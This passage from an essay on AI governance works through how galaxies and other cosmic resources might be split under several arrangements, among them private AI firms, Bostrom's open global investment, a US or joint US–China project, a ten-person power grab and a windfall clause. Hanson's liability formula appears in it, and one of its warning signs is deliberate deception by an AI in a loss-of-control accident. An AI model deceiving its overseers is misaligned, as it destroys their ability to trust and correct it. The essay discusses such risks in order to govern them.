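where *c* is the speed of light. Say the weaker of two powers controls 49 per cent of the solar system's resources and makes half of them into probes. These travel at 86.6 per cent of light speed. The stronger power, with 51 per cent, sends identical probes to the same galaxies and has a little more energy left over, so its probes reach 87.7 per cent. Ignoring the expansion of space, they get to a galaxy a billion light-years away 14.5 million years earlier. A lead of two percentage points has won all 20 billion galaxy shares.

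The weaker power could send fewer, faster probes to the best galaxies, but the stronger one could do the same if it found out. Secrecy would therefore help the weaker power. Dust and radiation could help it too, because they destroy probes that travel too fast. If both powers can reach the highest safe speed, the stronger one's extra energy gives it no advantage. Without secrecy or this speed limit, the weaker power can expect to get nothing, so it has a strong reason to attack before anyone launches.

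Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks somebody will probably have won the competition for resources before it reaches the galaxy. Stone divides the competition into three stages: control of Earth, through AI or self-copying machines; control of the Sun's energy, through a huge swarm of orbiting solar collectors; and control of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the second about 30 per cent, and the third almost nothing.

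In one of Stone's examples, someone spends $500 million to start a swarm that builds more of itself. Four years later its area has grown 80-fold, so a rival who notices only then would need $40 billion to catch up. Stone's critics reply that everyone with the technology would see this coming and start sooner. That would make a single winner less likely, but it would also make everyone rush.

### What space law allows

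The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming, using or occupying it. It says people should explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but it doesn't promise any country a particular share. Governments must also authorize and supervise whatever their companies do there. An article in The Space Review infers that companies can't appropriate anything that a country couldn't.

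In 2015, the US Congress took a more generous view, allowing American citizens to own and sell resources they recover from asteroids or elsewhere in space, subject to the country's international obligations (*Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*). People have interpreted this law in different ways, according to a second article in The Space Review. The law's defenders often compare it to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea.

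The comparison to fishing works less well if the crew can catch every fish. A company whose machines took apart an entire asteroid would own all the material without claiming the asteroid itself. With enough machines, it could do the same to a planet.

A presidential order of April 2020 says that the United States doesn't view space as a global commons. It also rejects the Moon Agreement, which only 17 of the 95 members of the UN's space committee had ratified. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, so a government that gave notice on the day it launched its probes would be free of the treaty before they had travelled a light-year.

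### SpaceX's head start

If the race began tomorrow, SpaceX would be well ahead. Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026) puts the company's 2025 payload at 2,330 tonnes, 81 per cent of the world total. SpaceX's share in 2014 was under 10 per cent, according to the Bennett School (2026). In July 2026 the company owned about 65 per cent of the active satellites in low orbit, according to Phenomenal World.

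In November 2026, the launch tower caught SpaceX's Starship on its return from orbit, the first time anyone had recovered a fully reusable upper stage. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to start launching AI computers into orbit as early as 2028. Rivals are catching up in some areas. OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* notes that China recovered an orbital rocket's booster for the first time in 2026.

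SpaceX launched about 4.3 times as many tonnes as everyone else combined, but that lead matters less than it seems to. If self-copying factories in space doubled every month, a rival that started with a 4.3-fold disadvantage would be only about two months behind, since 4.3 is a little over two doublings. A better factory design could make up the difference.

SpaceX's ability to turn customers away may matter more. Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, describes American government agencies and companies as dependent on SpaceX to reach orbit, and asks what happens if it stops prioritizing launches of its competitors' payloads. SpaceX has reportedly stopped taking new commercial bookings for its Falcon rockets, apparently because it would rather launch its own satellites. A rival with an excellent factory design can't start doubling without a rocket to launch it. The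 US government could intervene, since SpaceX needs its permission to launch.

### Private AI companies as they are

AI companies could also get most of the galaxies without a race between rockets, if they end up owning most of the economy. Their boards and controlling shareholders would then make the decisions. Buying stock gives people a claim on the profits but not necessarily any control. For example, SpaceX, xAI's owner, raised $85.7 billion from the public in June 2026, according to Milbank's *June 2026 Space Business Review* (2026), but Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* reports that Elon Musk has 85 per cent of the votes.

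The price of $25,000 per galaxy share assumes that all assets keep their relative value. Suppose the AI companies are worth $5 trillion today, 1 per cent of the world's assets, and end up with half of everything. Then one galaxy share would take $500 in AI stock or $49,500 in other assets. A nurse whose $25,000 pension was spread across all the world's assets in proportion to their value would have $250 in AI stock and would still get one galaxy share. A nurse with the same pension but no AI stock would get about half a share, and an employee with $5 million in AI stock would get 10,000 shares.

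Under this arrangement, early owners gain enormously if AI companies do much better than investors now expect. People without stock lose, and everyone else may lose too if companies skimp on safety to stay ahead of one another.

The arrangement could also fail if a government takes over the companies. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading their factories across important political districts. AI companies employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for job losses, so they would have less political support in a dispute over who keeps the profits.

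### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sell shares to people and governments all over the world, including America's rivals. He uses AGI to mean AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. A single country might be allowed to buy up to 20 per cent.

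The host government could still collect ordinary taxes and regulate the company, for example by blocking dangerous products or halting development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their stakes.

Bostrom suggests several ways to make this promise harder to break. The company could keep some data centres abroad, or design them to run only while enough countries keep sending a signed message. For example, if nine countries had keys and the data centres needed messages from four of them, any six could shut them down by staying silent.

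He also wants politicians and wealthy people to own shares, so that they have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. But an official with a large stake in the company also has a reason not to halt a dangerous model.

Voting power need not be proportional to financial stake. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while Class B and Class C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. If one share in 100 were Class C and the rest were Class A, Class C holders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but his model doesn't guarantee it.

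His case rests mostly on the alternatives. He discusses three:

- A Manhattan Project, in which the US government builds AGI itself, would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who aren't American.
- A project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would include more countries. But it might be slow, and it would be hard to keep secrets with staff from all over the world.
- Intelsat, the satellite consortium, paid its member countries a return on their investment, but Bostrom's model would also let individuals and companies buy in.

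None of these arrangements would stop other countries from building their own AI. Intelsat's members still faced Intersputnik, a rival Soviet-led network. Open investment wouldn't stop them either, though Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the leading company would feel less need to hurry. He prefers open investment partly because companies, shares and property law already exist.

He also compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which would be 0.96 if Americans shared everything equally and nobody else got anything. For worldwide stock ownership it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal.

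But the largest individual holdings would differ greatly, which these figures don't show. The American project would give about 340 million people 59 galaxy shares each and nobody more, while open investment could give a founder millions. Someone who mainly fears oligarchs could reasonably prefer the American project, while someone who mainly fears one country owning the universe should prefer open investment.

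One objection is that people without savings would get nothing. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but doubts that they would have more under any realistic alternative. Governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for them, and taxes could pay for services or handouts.

Rich countries are in the best position to buy galaxy shares for their citizens. Norway's state fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, enough to buy 80 million shares at $25,000 each, or about 14 for every Norwegian, including those without savings. An Indian nurse without savings would depend on the generosity of another country's government.

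Wei Dai objects to how much early investors would get. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, believing that another AI company would make extinction more likely. Anthropic's public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, so $1 million invested at the earlier valuation would have become $1.5 billion before dilution, enough for 60,000 galaxy shares. Bostrom's model would let early investors keep such gains, even if they had made the world more dangerous.

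One argument for letting early investors keep their full share is that they followed the existing rules, and a society should be slow to confiscate what people gained that way. This is a fair argument for leaving them a good return, but it is less persuasive for 60,000 galaxies, because nobody promised them that much.

Bostrom's model also allows the host country to tax very large fortunes more heavily, provided the rate stays well short of confiscation. Hanson has suggested making AI companies liable for extra damages when an accident shows signs of a loss of control. His formula is

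*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm done, lawmakers would set the numbers *M* and *F*, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs, such as deliberate deception by the AI, contributed to the harm. If *F* were 2 and five signs were present, the company would pay at least 32 times the harm. This would make owners pay for near misses, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

Open investment could also fail if events move too fast. Bostrom accepts that regulators can't keep up with a very rapid takeoff, and that much would then depend on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. Millions of small shareholders would have little say during the takeoff, when it would matter most.

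### A project run by one state

If the US government took over the AI companies, the president, senior officials and whoever ran the project would make the decisions. Voters would choose some of these people but might know little about what they were doing. Bostrom gives the example of Harry Truman, who didn't know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice-president.

If the US government divided everything equally among its citizens, Americans would in theory be the winners, with 59 galaxy shares each. If a Chinese project did the same, each Chinese citizen would get about 14. If the US government took over the company, the founder would probably get money for it, since the constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property. But the founder could buy galaxies with that money only if the government sold them. If the government divided them equally and sold none,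 the founder and the safety researcher would get the same number of shares.

Everyone else would depend on American generosity, since foreigners couldn't vote on how to divide the universe. Americans could easily spare a tenth of it, which would give each foreigner about a quarter of a galaxy and reduce each American's share from 59 galaxies to 53.

A national project also gives rival governments strong reasons to speed up, steal the technology or sabotage it. And the officials in charge might decide not to share the gains with their own citizens. They would control the most powerful AI in the world and face less outside scrutiny than a public company would.

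### A deal between the United States and China

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop racing and take half of the universe each. If each government divided its half equally among its citizens, each American would get 29 galaxy shares and each Chinese citizen would get seven.

An American government that expected to win might refuse the deal, because with a 60 per cent chance of winning a race it could expect 35 shares per citizen. If the race also had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, that would fall to 28, slightly less than the deal offers. So the deal depends on both governments taking the danger seriously and neither feeling too sure of victory. Bostrom thinks there is little prospect at present of both countries closing their own projects in favour of a joint one.

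The other 78 per cent of humanity would get nothing unless somebody gave them a share. A few countries could insist on one because they could delay the project. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. India has more people than either superpower but no comparable way to delay the project.

Under the deal, each government could divide its half as it liked. An American founder might get hundreds of thousands of galaxy shares if the US government divided its half by ownership, or 29 if it divided its half equally. The rest of the world would have no say in either case.

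Cheating is the main danger. A hidden data centre could give one side a decisive lead, so each government would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the other's most secret facilities. The companies would have to stop as well, including any with a large enough space business to work beyond the inspectors' reach. AI could eventually help enforce the treaty, but the two sides would have to trust each other until that AI was built.

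### Ten people in charge

A small group within a company, a government or the joint project could take power. Past dictators needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who could refuse to cooperate. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, making such refusals much less of an obstacle.

If ten plotters took control and divided the universe equally, each would get two billion galaxy shares. The founder would gain only by being one of the ten, and owning 1 per cent of a company wouldn't secure a place. An engineer who could change the AI's instructions might be more useful to the plotters than a billionaire.

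The group of ten might shrink. If nine members removed the tenth, each of their shares would rise by 11 per cent. If only two were left, either could double their share by removing the other. The ten could try to prevent this by building an AI that protects all of them, but whoever built it could cheat.

Other people might still live well on gifts, though they would have no recourse if none came. If one of the ten gave away a thousandth of a two-billion-share holding, everyone alive would get a four-thousandth of a galaxy share, which is still millions of stars.

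### The windfall clause

Most of these arrangements leave room for redistribution. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Signing would cost a company little, because it would pay only if it became far richer than any company has ever been.

In their illustration, a company gives nothing until its yearly profits reach 0.1 per cent of world output. It then gives 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above that. A company earning 10 per cent of world output would therefore give away

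0.9 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.20 = 1.8

per cent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, that would be $2.2 trillion, or about $270 for each person alive.

This clause might not cover galaxies, because a company that kept them without selling them might never record a profit. If the same rates applied to the galaxies themselves and one company took them all, it would give away about 47 per cent of them, or 1.2 galaxy shares per person.

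The promise must still be enforceable after the company succeeds. A court can make an ordinary company pay, but a company with half the world's income and the best AI might be able to ignore the court. The clause is therefore most useful for windfalls that are very large, but not so large that the company can defy a court.

### Cash, capital accounts and wealth funds

Governments could instead tax AI companies and their owners and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control people get over the capital that produces their income.

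| Proposal | What people get | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Private owners, whom the government can tax and regulate |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Each person, as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a way to stop the machines | Each person, directly |

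Under the first proposal, people depend on the government to keep taxing and on the owners to keep paying. State funds and individual shareholders still collect dividends if a company moves abroad. Kill switches would let people stop machines that they own, much as workers today can stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch proposal mainly to illustrate the principle, and accept that it could go badly wrong.

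They aren't sure that control matters so much. Rich countries already support many people whose labour isn't worth much to employers, especially the elderly, and that could continue indefinitely. But the elderly can vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. Robot owners would have no similar reason to support people without capital.

Governments could also hand out money and let people buy their own shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons this might not be enough. People might save too little because they grew up in a world where they could always work. If a few owners controlled all the machines, they could threaten everybody else, so each person who owns some capital helps protect the others. And a large fund may get better investments than millions of small savers.

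The choice between cash and capital may matter even more in dividing the universe than it does on Earth. A nurse who spends a generous yearly payment on housing and travel ends up owning no galaxies. If a tenth of all galaxy shares, or two billion, went into personal accounts, everyone alive would own a quarter of a share. If a world fund held those shares instead, the nurse would have nothing to sell, but the fund could pay dividends to people born much later.

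### Five people under eleven arrangements

The table compares five people. The founder owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1.75 trillion, a stake of $17.5 billion. The employee has $5 million in the same company's stock. The third person has roughly the median wealth of the world's adults, assumed here to be $10,000, and lives in neither the United States nor China. The safety researcher is American and has no savings. The last person is born in 2100 and inherits nothing.

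The entries are in galaxy shares, and those based on wealth are calculated from the price of $25,000 per share. Entries with a question mark are guesses because they depend on who wins, what the winners choose to do, or how well AI stock performs.

| Arrangement | Founder | Employee | Median wealth | Safety researcher | Born in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and the founder's company takes everything | 200 million? | 57,000? | 0? | 0? | 0? |
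| Private companies, all assets keep their relative value | 700,000 | 200 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Private companies, AI stock ends up with half | 35 million? | 10,000? | 0.2? | 0 | 0 |
| Open investment, AI stock ends up with half | 35 million? | 10,000? | 2.2? | 0 | 0 |
| American project, equal among citizens | 59? | 59? | 0? | 59? | 0? |
| US–China deal, half each, equal among citizens | 29? | 29? | 0? | 29? | 0? |
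| Ten people seize power | 2 billion or 0? | 0? | 0? | 0? | 0? |
| Equal shares for everyone alive, as in *Plan A* | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One company takes everything but honours a windfall clause | 106 million? | 30,000? | 1.2? | 1.2? | 0? |
| By wealth, with a tenth in capital accounts | 630,000 | 180 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| By wealth, with a tenth in a world fund | 630,000 | 180 | 0.6? | 0.2? | 0.2? |

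In the row for open investment, the person with median wealth has put $1,000 of the $10,000 into AI stock, which accounts for two of the 2.2 galaxy shares. That is the best case for Bostrom's model, because if investors already expected AI companies to end up with half of everything, they would have bid up the stock and the $1,000 would buy much less. The last row assumes that ten billion people will be alive in 2100, each with an equal claim on the fund.

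A founder who values each extra galaxy as much as the last and isn't put off by the danger would choose a private race over an American project, even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The winner would get 200 million galaxy shares, so that chance is worth 200 shares on average, more than three times the 59 from the project. A founder who wants one long and comfortable life should prefer the project's 59 shares.

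The safety researcher does best under the American project, but only because of their American citizenship. A Kenyan colleague who had done the same work would get nothing. Rewarding both would require adding a fund for past contributions. Kwa suggested 200 galaxy shares for averting a one-in-a-million risk of doom, and at that rate either researcher could get more from the fund than from American citizenship.

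Only the world fund gives anything to the person born in 2100, and only if voters leave its galaxies alone until then.
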